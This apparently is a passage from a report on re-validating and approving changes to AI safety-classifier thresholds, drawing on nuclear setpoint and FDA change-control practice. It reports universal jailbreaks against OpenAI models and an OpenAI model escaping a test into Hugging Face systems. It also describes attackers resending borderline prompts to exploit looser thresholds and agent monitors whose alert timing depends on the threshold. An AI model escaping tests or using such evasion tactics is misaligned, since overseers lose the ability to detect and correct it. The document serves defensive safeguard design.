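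Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring testers with a record of getting past safeguards, paying them more when they succeed, and giving them at least as much information as a real attacker would have. The testers should not own shares in the company, since a successful attack could delay a product. If the exercise after a threshold change lasts only a week, the company should tell them the old and new values so they don't spend that time working out what changed.

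A small change in the threshold can remove nearly all protection against one type of attack, as the MTK results showed, so a move from, say, 0.50 to 0.52 is not enough reason to choose the short exercise. The company should first count how many stored attacks of each type score between the old and new thresholds. If almost none do, a short exercise may be enough to check for surprises. If a whole type does, the testers should concentrate on that type and test for longer.

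The company can also start with a week of testing, stop if the testers get past the new threshold, and otherwise continue the same exercise until it has enough hours to support the claim in its risk assessment. It should decide beforehand how many hours that is, so that nobody ends the exercise early just because the results look good.

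## Deciding how much re-validation a change needs and who approves it

A company does better to decide in advance how much testing a threshold change needs. If it decides only after someone has asked for a change, it will be tempted to test least when it is in the greatest hurry. It could re-validate after every change, let operators move the threshold freely within a range it has already tested, or rely mainly on continuous monitoring and re-validate only when the monitoring finds a problem.

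### Three possible rules

Re-validating after every change is the simplest rule, and the best argument for it is that people are bad at telling which changes are small. In *Change Control for AI Systems in Regulated Labs*, an article for laboratory managers, Bradley counts confidence thresholds among the settings whose changes are easiest to overlook, because adjusting one doesn't feel like changing the model. The rule also prevents small changes from adding up to a large one without review. A company that raises its threshold by 0.05 six times goes from 0.50 to 0.80, though no single step looked important.

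If every threshold change requires a full red-team exercise of 1,700 hours, a company that makes ten changes a year needs nine or ten full-time testers for this alone. To avoid that work, staff will probably leave a bad threshold in place for months or call the change something else, such as a customer exemption. They may also reduce re-validation to signing a form. And if the company has to finish an exercise before it can tighten a safeguard, attackers can keep exploiting the weaker version in the meantime.

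A pre-approved range lets one validation exercise cover many threshold changes. The company tests the loosest and strictest thresholds it might want, and operators can then choose any value in between. This works as long as the classifier is unchanged, because a red-team result at the loosest threshold is then a worst case for every stricter one.

Operators who hear constant complaints are likely to set thresholds at the loose end of the permitted range and then ask for a wider one. The permission can also stay in force after its evidence is out of date, for example when traffic changes. Loosening both a first-stage probe and the main classifier within their ranges can let through more attacks than loosening either alone, because the two may miss different attacks.

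Supporters of continuous monitoring can point out that a live service keeps changing after it is tested. In one of Shire and Kim's comparisons, a model update halved a probe's catch rate even though the threshold hadn't changed. A company that re-validates only after deliberately changing the threshold would miss that drop.

But monitoring is slow to reveal misses. Suppose the company raises its threshold from 0.50 to 0.60 and confirmed cases fall from 95 a day to 92. The drop would take around six weeks to stand out from the usual daily variation, and by then the classifier would have missed about 125 more harmful exchanges. This may be acceptable for a spam filter, because the company can correct the setting and little harm is done, but monitoring is a poor way to find out that a bioweapons classifier has become too loose.

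The most workable arrangement probably combines a range for routine changes, re-validation for anything outside it, and monitoring to show when the evidence for the range is out of date. Nuclear regulators have used a similar arrangement for years.

### How nuclear plants choose a trip point

A nuclear reactor has instruments that shut it down automatically when a measurement such as pressure passes a set value, called the setpoint. Raising a high-pressure setpoint loosens the protection, just as raising a classifier's threshold does. Under section 50.36 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the plant must choose any setpoint that protects a safety limit so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the plant exceeds that limit.

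Engineers find the setpoint by working inwards from the safety limit. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), also called Regulatory Guide 1.105, endorses an industry standard for doing this. Take an invented reactor whose pressure must never exceed 180 bar:

1. The safety analysis shows that pressure will stay below 180 bar if the shutdown starts by the time it reaches 170. This value, 170 bar, is the analytical limit.
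2. The instrument may read too low. Engineers estimate two independent random errors of 2 and 1.5 bar and a constant error of 0.5 bar, which gives a total allowance of √(2² + 1.5²) + 0.5 = 3 bar.
3. Subtracting the allowance gives 167 bar, the limiting trip setpoint. If the true pressure is 170 and the instrument reads 3 bar low, it shows 167 and the reactor still trips.
4. The plant sets the instrument slightly lower again, at 166 bar, to leave some room.

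The standard requires the estimate for each random error to cover 95% of the errors with 95% confidence. If engineers have too few measurements for that, they have to use a cautious upper bound and document where it came from.

Instruments also drift. The NRC gives the example of a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its range every six months but stays in service for 24 months. Adding the drift from the four six-month periods gives 1%. Combining the four drifts as independent random errors gives √4 × 0.25%, or 0.5%. The NRC and the industry have debated which method is right. The same question arises for a classifier that loses one percentage point of its catch rate every three months as new jailbreaks appear. These losses all go in the same direction, so a cautious developer would add them.

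The industry adopted formal methods after some bad experiences. According to ISA (2000), the automation society that publishes the standard, some plants had put the setpoint exactly at the limit, with no margin for error. Others had put it so close to the end of the instrument's scale that drift carried it off the scale and the trip could no longer happen. A classifier can fail the same way if its threshold is 0.95 and a retrained version never scores above 0.93.

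When plants introduced formal setpoint reviews, they found that the values in their calibration procedures sometimes conflicted with the engineering calculations. An AI developer may find the same mismatch between its configuration files and its risk assessment.

### Which changes need the regulator's consent

A nuclear plant's limiting settings are in its technical specifications, which are part of its licence, so changing one normally requires a licence amendment. Section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, covers other changes. A plant can make these without an amendment only if its technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria.

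Under four of the criteria, the plant needs consent if the change would more than minimally increase how often accidents happen, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or the consequences of either. It also needs consent if the change could cause a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result. The other two criteria cover changes that exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers around radioactive material, and changes that depart from the method used in the safety analysis.

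AI developers would benefit from copying section 50.59's criterion about changes to evaluation methods. Without it, a team that wants a threshold of 0.60 could get it approved by switching to an easier set of test attacks. Under a similar rule, the switch itself would need approval unless the new method gave results that were conservative or essentially the same.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires a plant to explain in a written evaluation why each change it made under this rule didn't need an amendment. The plant sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months and keeps the records of changes to the facility until the licence ends. For changes that do need an amendment, one of the tests in section 50.92, copied in FindLaw's *Issuance of amendment*, is whether the change significantly reduces a margin of safety.

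The NRC can approve a nuclear plant's setpoint control programme, which includes an accepted method for calculating setpoints. The plant can then keep the values outside its technical specifications and revise them without a licence amendment. This resembles a pre-approved range, except that the NRC approves how the plant calculates the values.

Since 1994, the industry standard has also allowed less rigorous methods for less important setpoints. An advisory committee to the NRC supported this graded approach when it reviewed the previous edition of the guide. An AI developer could likewise require more evidence for a change to its bioweapons classifier than for one to its spam filter.

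### The FDA's change control plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, some of which are themselves classifiers, so its cases are closer to AI safeguards. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission for each. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a new edition of a December 2024 text.

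In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The manufacturer describes a limited number of specific changes, sets out how it will test each one against pass marks fixed in advance, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer must record the failure and leave the device unchanged, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan. A manufacturer that departs from its plan can face legal action.

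The manufacturer has to compare each modified device with both the original and the latest version. Suppose a plan allowed each new version to catch one percentage point less than the one before. Five changes could then lower the catch rate from 95% to 90%, and every change would pass. If the plan also limited the total loss from the original to two points, the third change would fail.

The FDA deals with changed operating points through sensitivity, its term for the catch rate, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that a device correctly leaves alone. It asks manufacturers how they will check that an improvement in one doesn't make the other unacceptably worse. The guidance includes invented examples, and two of them lead to opposite answers for a threshold change:

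- The maker of an alarm for intensive care wants fewer false alarms. Its plan allows this if sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original device's.
- The maker of an ultrasound assistant promises that a new version will be significantly better on both sensitivity and specificity.

Moving the threshold of an unchanged classifier improves one rate and worsens the other, so it could meet the alarm's test but never the ultrasound assistant's. The alarm's plan covers only retraining, though, so its maker would have to list threshold changes in the plan before using it for them. The FDA also reserves these plans for changes meant to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, so a manufacturer would have trouble using one to raise a threshold only to save on staff. Under an earlier FDA document on AI software, changes to controls that prevent significant harm may need a new submission,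 and an AI developer's classifier is a control of this kind.

Sometimes the user makes the change. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter on medical device regulation, explains that in the European Union a hospital that deliberately takes a device beyond the manufacturer's approved range takes on the manufacturer's responsibilities. An AI developer that lets business customers adjust a filter could put a similar rule in its contracts. That would settle who has to do the new assessment, but it wouldn't make a loosened filter safer.

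### Where the comparison with AI fails

The errors of a reactor's pressure gauge are largely unrelated to whether an accident is under way, so an allowance that covers 95% of them gives real protection. Attackers, however, search for the errors of a classifier or monitor and reuse the ones they find. An allowance calculated from stored attacks therefore gives much weaker assurance than the same calculation for a pressure gauge, and the developer also needs red-team results.

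The same problem weakens the comparison with medical devices. A patient's heart doesn't change its rhythm to avoid setting off an alarm.

Attackers can also exploit changes to a threshold. A prompt that scores 0.52 is blocked when the threshold is 0.50, but an attacker can resend it every day and get an answer once an operator chooses 0.55. Over a few months, patient attackers in effect face the loosest threshold the company has used. The risk assessment should therefore assume the loosest value in the range, even if operators rarely choose it.

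Retraining a classifier may also change what a score of 0.55 means, whereas a pressure of 170 bar will mean the same next year. Engineers can calculate what pressure a steel vessel will withstand, but an AI developer gets its minimum catch rate from an uplift model with very uncertain parameters. AI developers can copy the nuclear procedure, but they should have less confidence in the result, so their ranges should be narrower and expire sooner.

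### A pre-approved range for the example assistant

Suppose the invented company rewrites its risk assessment so that it needs a catch rate of at least 90%, where it used to rely on the measured 95%. This minimum plays the part of the analytical limit. The red team then writes 400 new attacks, which the company keeps out of the classifier's training data, and the company scores them with version 12:

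| Threshold | Attacks caught | Catch rate | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 380 of 400 | 95% | about 92–97% | Passes |
| 0.55 | 376 of 400 | 94% | about 91–96% | Passes |
| 0.60 | 368 of 400 | 92% | about 89–94% | Fails |

A catch rate of 92% looks safely above 90%, but with only 400 attacks the true rate could plausibly be 89%. The lower end of the interval has to be at least 90%, so 0.60 fails. The company can work out the pass mark before it tests anything:

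lowest passing catch rate = 0.90 + 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 400) ≈ 0.929

The classifier therefore has to catch at least 372 of the 400 attacks.

This rule will sometimes reject a threshold that is good enough. If the company believes 0.60 is one of these, it can run a larger test. With about 870 attacks, a catch rate of 92% would pass. But the company has to fix the number of attacks beforehand, and can't keep drawing new sets of 400 until one passes. A threshold with a true catch rate of exactly 90% would pass a single test less than 3% of the time, but would have a more than 20% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

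The pass for 0.55 also depends on the 400 attacks being substantially different from one another.

Other claims besides the catch rate depend on the threshold. The red team also attacks the complete product at 0.55 and needs 85 days of evasion to get its 60 answers, compared with 100 days at 0.50. Adding the 20 days of work brings the attack to 105 days. If 3% of attackers would keep going that long, the expected number of deaths is 15 a year with the assistant and 5 without it. The uplift is therefore 10 deaths a year, below the limit of 20.

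The company's reviewers can handle 10,560 triggers a day. A shadow run at a threshold of 0.45 produces about 12,000 a day, so the company sets the strict end of the range at 0.50 until it hires more reviewers.

Languages other than English need separate treatment. At a threshold of 0.50, the classifier catches only about 90% of harmful exchanges in those languages, and a higher threshold can only reduce that. If the assessment needs at least 90% in every language, the company can't raise the threshold for languages other than English. It also has to check each attack technique separately.

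The company ends up with a range of 0.50 to 0.55 for English and a fixed threshold of 0.50 for all other languages. The approval lapses after three months, or sooner if someone reports a universal jailbreak or the company retrains the classifier, replaces the model behind it, adds a first stage, exempts a customer or changes what happens after a trigger.

This range is narrow. More test attacks and more reviewers could widen it a little, but not enough to include the 0.80 threshold that the company originally wanted. The best estimate of the catch rate at 0.80 is 85%, so more testing would only confirm that the rate is too low. To use 0.80, the company would have to change the assessment itself or add another safeguard.

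### Whether tightening needs re-validation

Tightening should not be exempt from these requirements, even though a lower threshold on the same classifier catches everything the old one caught. That property is very useful in an emergency. If a new jailbreak is spreading and its prompts score between 0.40 and 0.50, the company can stop it within minutes by lowering the threshold to 0.40, while a retrained classifier might take days to deploy.

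But the assessment also relies on people reviewing the triggers. Suppose the lower threshold produces 30,000 triggers a day and the reviewers can handle 10,560. The backlog then grows by 19,440 a day and reaches about 136,000 after a week. If reviewers work through the queue in order, they will reach a case that arrives on the eighth day almost two weeks later. Reviewing the highest scores first would reduce the damage, but the claim that staff review every trigger within a day would still be false.

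Account suspensions rise too. Kramár and colleagues' probe falsely flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security. At that rate, the company's five-trigger rule would suspend a security engineer's account after about 43 such conversations. The same could happen to a doctor who treats poisonings and often asks about lethal doses.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group Talos, describes how a model's refusal delayed defenders. In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with its usual cloud model, which refused the request. The company lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run without such restrictions. Bianco argues that most organisations lack the expertise to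 switch as quickly as Hugging Face did.

The case is good evidence that refusals can delay defenders in a real emergency. It is weaker evidence about thresholds, because Bianco doesn't say how long the delay was or whether a classifier or the model's own training caused the refusal. He also writes for a security vendor, and his audience is defenders, whose work is disrupted by refusals. He advises them to track how often their models refuse and to keep a fallback ready. If many do, some legitimate work and some misuse will move to models that the original developer can't monitor. The developer's own figures may then improve even though the misuse continues elsewhere.

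Tightening a monitor on agents can also cause harm by interrupting tasks. For example, an agent stopped halfway through moving a customer's files may leave the files in a worse state than if it had never started.

Nuclear practice offers some support for checking changes in both directions. When technicians test an instrument, they compare the point at which it trips with a band around the intended setpoint. The NRC expects the plant to evaluate the instrument if the result falls outside the band on either side, including when it trips too early.

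Tightening a threshold outside the approved range requires a check on false alarms, reviewer workload and suspensions, but rarely a new red-team exercise. A shadow run can supply most of the figures in a week. In an emergency, the company can tighten the threshold first and check afterwards.

### Emergency changes

Anthropic brought in an emergency cyber classifier in July 2026. In an emergency, the invented company lets one person on call lower the threshold without tests. The same person may restore the last approved value if a fault in a new setting starts blocking everyone, but may not choose a looser value that nobody has tested. Whoever makes the change records the time, the old and new values, and the reason.

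Each emergency change has an expiry date, for example 72 hours later, because temporary settings otherwise tend to become permanent. The company has to decide in advance what happens if nobody acts by then. Returning the threshold to 0.50 automatically could let an attack resume, so a tightened threshold should stay in force while the system alerts a second approver. The approver then has to restore the old value or renew the new one and give a reason. After two weeks, the change has to go through normal approval.

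Loosening a filter, unlike tightening it, should be temporary by default. Suppose a hospital can't get answers during an outbreak, and two approvers agree to relax the filter for its staff. That permission should end automatically so that the filter doesn't stay weak if everyone forgets about it.

Within a week of the change, people who weren't involved in it should review it. They read a sample of the exchanges that only the new threshold caught. If almost none are attacks, the company can restore the old threshold. If many are, it should first retrain the classifier to recognise them. The reviewers also check the backlog and reinstate users whom the company suspended by mistake. If the company uses the emergency procedure often, say five times in three months, its normal approval process is probably too slow.

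### Who should sign

The team that handles complaints or pays for reviewers usually asks for a higher threshold, and it knows the problem best. But it shouldn't approve the change alone, because it sees the benefits within days, while the additional misses don't appear in any metric it is responsible for. This can lead to alert limits based on the number of investigators, as at U.S. Bank.

Bradley recommends a similar division of work for laboratories. The technical team identifies and describes the change, and the quality department decides how much re-validation it needs. This is advice from the trade press, without data on how well it works, but the reasoning carries over to AI developers. The invented company could divide the decisions like this:

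| Change | Evidence needed first | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Any move inside the range | Confirmation that the range is still valid | Operator on duty, who logs it |
| Tightening outside the range | Shadow run, reviewer capacity, effect on suspensions | Head of safeguards and review manager |
| Loosening outside the range | New catch-rate test, red-team exercise and uplift estimate | Risk assessment lead and head of safeguards |
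| Emergency tightening | None | Person on call, with a review within a week |

An approver can also be biased toward strict thresholds. If the company judges them only on missed attacks, they have a reason to refuse any loosening, even when the filter blocks many nurses and security engineers. Approvers should therefore see the expected misses and false alarms side by side. If the product team and the approver still disagree, a senior executive should decide and put the reasons in writing.

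A second signature adds little if the second signer relies on the first signer's summary. The second signer needs access to the raw scores and the authority to order another test. The company can also set its configuration system to reject any threshold outside the range until two people from different teams have approved it.

The approval record should let someone who wasn't there reconstruct the decision. It contains:

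- the old and new thresholds, the classifier version, and the products, languages and customers affected
- the reason for the change, including a shortage of reviewers if that is the reason
- the catch rate and false-alarm rate at both thresholds, with their intervals and the pass marks set beforehand
- every test that the team ran, including those that failed
- each claim in the risk assessment that depends on the threshold, with the new evidence or the reason why the old evidence still holds
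- the total change since the last full red-team exercise
- the names of those who proposed, tested and approved the change, and any objections
- the date or event that ends the approval, and the value to return to

For a threshold change inside the range, most of this is already on file and the operator only adds a line. Bradley advises recording the change even when it needs no re-testing, along with the name of the person who decided that. The company should also record the changes it refuses. If the record shows that a threshold of 0.60 failed with 368 of 400 attacks caught, the next engineer who wants that threshold will know that it needs a larger test, not a repeat of the same one in the hope of a luckier result.

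## Putting the change into service, watching it and reversing it

The invented company's approved range lets operators choose any threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 for English, and an operator now wants to move it from 0.50 to 0.55. A shadow run predicts that English triggers will fall from about 8,080 a day to about 6,180, which would bring the total for all languages down from 10,095 to about 8,200. The classifier should miss about six harmful exchanges a day instead of five. The company puts the change into service in five steps:

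1. Record the threshold, the classifier and the model it guards as one configuration.
2. Confirm that the live configuration is the one the company tested.
3. Switch it on for a small share of traffic.
4. Compare the results with the estimate.
5. Widen the release or reverse it.

### Matching the live configuration to the tested one

A threshold of 0.55 has meaning only for the classifier that produces the scores. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers (a kind of probe) separately for each model, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model. An appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the safeguards for a smaller model, GPT-6 Sol, as the same set that protects GPT-5.6 Sol. Because activation classifiers are trained for each model, the ones for GPT-6 Sol are presumably new, so the two models could have different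 catch rates.

The invented company therefore gives the whole combination a single number. Configuration 31 contains:

- the classifier version and its thresholds for each language and product
- the exact version of the guarded model
- any first stage and its threshold
- what happens after a trigger, and how many triggers lead to a suspension
- every exempted customer, and every system that runs without the classifier

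Changing any item creates a new configuration. A product name is too imprecise for the model's entry. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index lists an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so each name probably covers more than one version.

The last item on the list matters because a safeguard protects only the systems it runs on. OpenAI concluded from retrospective tests that its production safeguards would have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face. If so, the agents involved must have been running without them.

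Software can reduce a configuration to a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The company records the fingerprint with every test result, and its deployment tool blocks any configuration whose fingerprint doesn't match the one recorded with the tests. But the fingerprint covers only what is in the files. A server may still be running an old copy, or another rule may override the threshold.

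To catch this, the company sends stored exchanges that score around 0.52 through the live product. Under configuration 31, the English ones should pass and the ones in other languages should trigger the classifier. Most of a normal test set wouldn't help, because an exchange that scores 0.95, for example, triggers the classifier at both 0.50 and 0.55. The company repeats the check for every product and on every server, which takes minutes.

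Tests can have the wrong settings too. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a medical benchmark because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

### The GPT-5.5 test and later OpenAI models

A configuration problem also limited an outside test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model's safeguards against cyber misuse and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited answers to every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had provided, including in multi-turn agent tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration issue, so the institute could not verify the final configuration.

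Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a summary of the institute's own report, gives the same sequence of events. The Decoder does too, but it places the issue in "the deployed version", which would mean that customers also had it. OpenAI's wording suggests that only the testers' copy had the problem, and OpenAI is the more direct source. None of these accounts explains what the issue was, so it may not have involved a threshold.

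The six-hour figure is for safeguards that OpenAI later changed. The launched safeguards might have lasted longer, but the institute couldn't show that they would have. OpenAI reports that its final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from a separate set of external red-teaming campaigns, but it doesn't say whether the attacks it re-ran included the institute's jailbreak, or whether the outside testers carried out the final check themselves. Even blocking every known attack would reveal little about how long an expert would need to find a new one.

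A tester can check that their copy of the classifier works by first running a few stored exchanges whose correct results the developer has supplied. If an exchange that should trigger the classifier fails to trigger it, the tester finds out in the first ten minutes, while the developer still has time to provide a working copy.

UK AISI and OpenAI went through several rounds of testing and repair on GPT-5.6, which was released in July. OpenAI reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The testers could see the monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and, as they worked, the classifiers' labels, so a real attacker would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks before launch. The card doesn't report that the institute tested those fixes, and the institute expected more red-teaming to find similar attacks.

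OpenAI re-tested its own strongest attack, a universal jailbreak found by an automated search. The jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after further fixes. This is good evidence that OpenAI closed that particular gap.

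OpenAI made such re-tests a larger part of its work on Astra. It ran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against the model together with its safeguards and found no material regressions. New searches found more jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. OpenAI added fixes and was still testing them against new attacks when it published the card.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested Astra and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it thought they should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones. The card's section on jailbreak testing doesn't state whether the four organisations or SecureBio tested the exact configuration that OpenAI launched, and it describes no test by UK AISI. A developer could show which configuration was tested by printing its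 fingerprint beside each result.

### Releasing to a small share of traffic

Once the live checks pass, the invented company switches on the 0.55 threshold for 5% of English-speaking accounts. It selects whole accounts rather than individual exchanges. If it selected exchanges, someone whose prompt scored 0.52 could keep resending it until it fell into the 5% with the looser threshold, and would have about a 23% chance of succeeding within the five attempts that lead to a suspension.

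The company expects about 309 triggers a day from these accounts, compared with about 404 if they had stayed at 0.50. Chance moves a count of that size by about 18 from day to day, so big mistakes show up quickly:

- About 404 triggers a day would suggest that the new threshold never took effect.
- About 309 would match the estimate.
- About 84 would suggest that somebody had typed 0.80.

One busy account can produce several triggers, so the real variation is somewhat larger. The company decides in advance to widen the release if the three-day total is within 10% of the estimate. It also watches the other 95% of accounts over the same days, in case a news story changes what everyone asks about.

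Such a comparison works only if the company measures both numbers the same way. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and estimated how often that model would produce disallowed content. OpenAI also wanted to check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, but it had since changed its method too much for a fair comparison.

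OpenAI tested the new method by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own past traffic, where it knew the true rates. The simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.2. That figure applies to the model's answers before any classifier acts on them, so it can't be used for trigger rates. But the invented company can run the same kind of test by estimating triggers at its current threshold without using the real count, then comparing the two.

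The small release gives almost no information about missed harm. The selected accounts produce about four harmful exchanges a day, and the company expects the classifier to miss 0.2 of them a day instead of 0.15, a difference too small to detect in any realistic trial period. The company can use the release to find a wrong setting or a broken connection, but the evidence about misses still has to come from the labelled attacks and the red team.

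If the first three days go well, the company extends the change to 25% of accounts for a week and then to everyone. The company skips these stages when it tightens a threshold in an emergency, because attackers could keep using any account still at the old threshold.

A developer can also stage a release by type of customer. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected the launch safeguards to hinder legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted, and planned to keep adjusting them. It had taken a similar approach with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models.

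Starting with a strict threshold makes sense when a developer knows little about a new model. Early mistakes then mostly consist of blocking users unnecessarily, and reviewers see the exchanges that a looser threshold would let through. Relaxing the threshold later still weakens the safeguard, so each relaxation needs its own evidence.

### Going back

Before the release, the operator writes down which configuration to return to and what would trigger the return. It also rehearses and times the switch back, so that it knows before an emergency how long the switch takes.

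To reverse a change, the operator should restore the whole configuration. Suppose a later release brings in classifier version 13 with a threshold of 0.55, and complaints rise. If the operator changes only the threshold back to 0.50, version 13 will run at 0.50, a combination nobody has tested. If the release also replaced the guarded model, the old probe won't work with the new model, so the company has to keep the old model available. The earlier configuration's approval must also still be valid. If someone has since published a universal jailbreak against that configuration, going back could make things worse.

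Reversing the change can't take back answers users have already received. About 1,900 English exchanges a day score between 0.50 and 0.55, so the 5% release lets through about 95 of them daily. If the company reverses the change after three days, it can review all 285 in about 24 hours of work. After a week at full release, it would have about 13,300 to review, which would take around 1,100 hours. The reviewers also need to work out which accounts would have reached five triggers under the old threshold.

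### Live indicators tied to the safety case

After full release, the company watches for signs that its safety case no longer holds. In safety engineering, a safety performance indicator is a measurement linked to a particular claim, with a limit beyond which the claim is in doubt. A dynamic safety case connects these measurements to the written argument, so software can mark a claim as open as soon as its indicator passes the limit.

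This differs from an ordinary dashboard because someone has decided beforehand what each number means for the argument. The invented company begins with four indicators and assigns each to an owner from its dependency record:

| Indicator | Claim it supports | Limit | Action when the limit is passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger rate | The measured operating point still applies to current traffic | More than 15% above or below the average for that weekday, two days running | Find the cause within a day and allow no loosening until then |
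| Reviewer backlog | Staff review every alert within a day | Oldest unreviewed trigger is 20 hours old | Bring in trained staff and review the highest scores first. At 24 hours, mark the claim as failed |
| Harmful exchanges found between 0.50 and 0.55 | The classifier catches at least 90% | Four in a monthly random sample of 2,400 | Return English to 0.50 and measure the catch rate again |
| Successful bounty reports | Getting 60 harmful answers takes about 85 days of evasion | One confirmed universal jailbreak | End the approval of the range, tighten if that blocks the attack, and repeat the red-team exercise |

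The backlog limit is 20 hours so that the company has four hours to act before the claim becomes false. The list of actions excludes raising the threshold beyond the approved range, though that would shorten the queue fastest.

The limit for harmful exchanges is four in a sample of 2,400 from a month's logs. The company expects one harmful exchange a day in the band between 0.50 and 0.55, so the sample should contain one or two. At that rate, it would reach the limit by chance in about 4% of months, so false alarms should be rare. If the true number rose to four a day, total misses would be about nine a day, close to the ten that the assessment allows, and the sample would reach the limit in about 74% of months. The indicator will therefore probably reveal a serious deterioration, but it may take a month or two.

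A month without bounty reports is hard to interpret. Twenty people may have attacked the product all month without success, or the participants may have moved to a competitor's better-paid programme. The company should record how many people took part and how many attacks they sent, and ask them to report partial successes as an early warning.

No set of indicators covers every assumption in a safety case, so the company still has to trace the effects of each known change by hand.

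### When the trigger rate moves but the threshold hasn't

Suppose triggers jump from 8,200 a day to 11,400 while the threshold stays the same. The traffic or the scores may have changed, attackers may be running a campaign, or the classifier may be broken. The company first reruns its stored exchanges through the live system, because their content hasn't changed, so their scores shouldn't have either.

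| Cause | Stored exchanges | Live triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Different traffic | Same scores as before | Spread over many accounts, with a steady rate within each product |
| Changed scores | Scores have shifted | Rates move in many products at once, often right after a release |
| Attack campaign | Same scores as before | Concentrated in new or linked accounts with similar prompts, and reviewers confirm more cases |
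| Broken classifier | Scores are missing, identical or wrong on some servers | Sudden drop or jump on the affected servers |

If the scores have shifted, the company needs to know whether the classifier or the model it guards has changed. It can keep two test sets, one of complete exchanges with saved answers and one of prompts that the current model answers afresh. If only the fresh answers score differently, the model is the likely cause. The company should generate several answers to each prompt to allow for random variation.

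If the scores are the same, the next step is to split the triggers by product. Suppose the coding product has 10% of traffic and a trigger rate of 0.37%, while everything else has a rate of 0.05%:

0.10 × 0.37% + 0.90 × 0.05% = 0.082%

That gives the usual 8,200 triggers a day. If a new business customer doubles the coding product's share to 20%, the total becomes:

0.20 × 0.37% + 0.80 × 0.05% = 0.114%

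The service now has 11,400 triggers a day, although neither product's trigger rate has changed and the classifier is working as before. The company's 110 reviewers can handle only 10,560 a day. An increase with a harmless cause can therefore still make the claim about timely review false.

An attack campaign, by contrast, might involve 600 new accounts that each reach five triggers before suspension. These accounts would add 3,000 triggers, many with nearly identical wording, and reviewers would confirm far more than the usual 94 cases a day.

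The most dangerous moment may come when the number of triggers falls again. The attackers may have given up, or they may have found a wording that scores 0.30, too low to trigger. Reviewers should check which it is by reading what the same accounts, and any accounts linked to them, sent after their last trigger.

A classifier can also break without passing any limit. Suppose one of ten servers fails and gives every exchange a score of 0. Triggers drop by 10% to about 7,380, which is inside the 15% band, but the catch rate falls from 94% to about 85%. Running the stored exchanges on every server daily would reveal the failure the same day. The company also has to decide what happens when a score is missing. Letting the exchange through keeps the product working but removes the protection. For requests about bioweapons, the company should probably block the answer until the classifier is working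 again.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

For agents, the threshold also affects how quickly people can respond. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes stronger safeguards for models still in development. It cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity.

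*OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes OpenAI's multi-stage monitoring system. Classifiers pick out suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning, tool use and actions. OpenAI designed the system to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting "concerning activity".

According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident*, teams should pause the activity if they can't show that a serious warning is false within the review period. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* describes a stricter rule: the flagged process stops immediately if nobody has cleared it after 30 minutes. Under either rule, a slow review pauses the agent instead of letting it continue.

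The 30 minutes begin when the system detects something, which may be well after the agent started misbehaving. Suppose an agent starts looking for a way out of its test environment at 10:00, and its score passes 0.50 at 10:05 and 0.80 at 10:40. The alert is due by 10:35 if the threshold is 0.50 and by 11:10 if it is 0.80, so the higher threshold may give the agent 70 minutes instead of 35 before anyone hears about it. The system meets its 30-minute target in both cases. A developer with this kind of target should also measure the time from the first harmful action, using staged incidents where it knows when that action took place.

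A lower threshold can cause delays too, because it sends more cases to the investigators. If they can't keep up, a queue forms, as it does for human reviewers, and a case may wait half an hour before an investigator opens it. With more alerts, teams will also fail to clear some in time and will have to pause harmless work.

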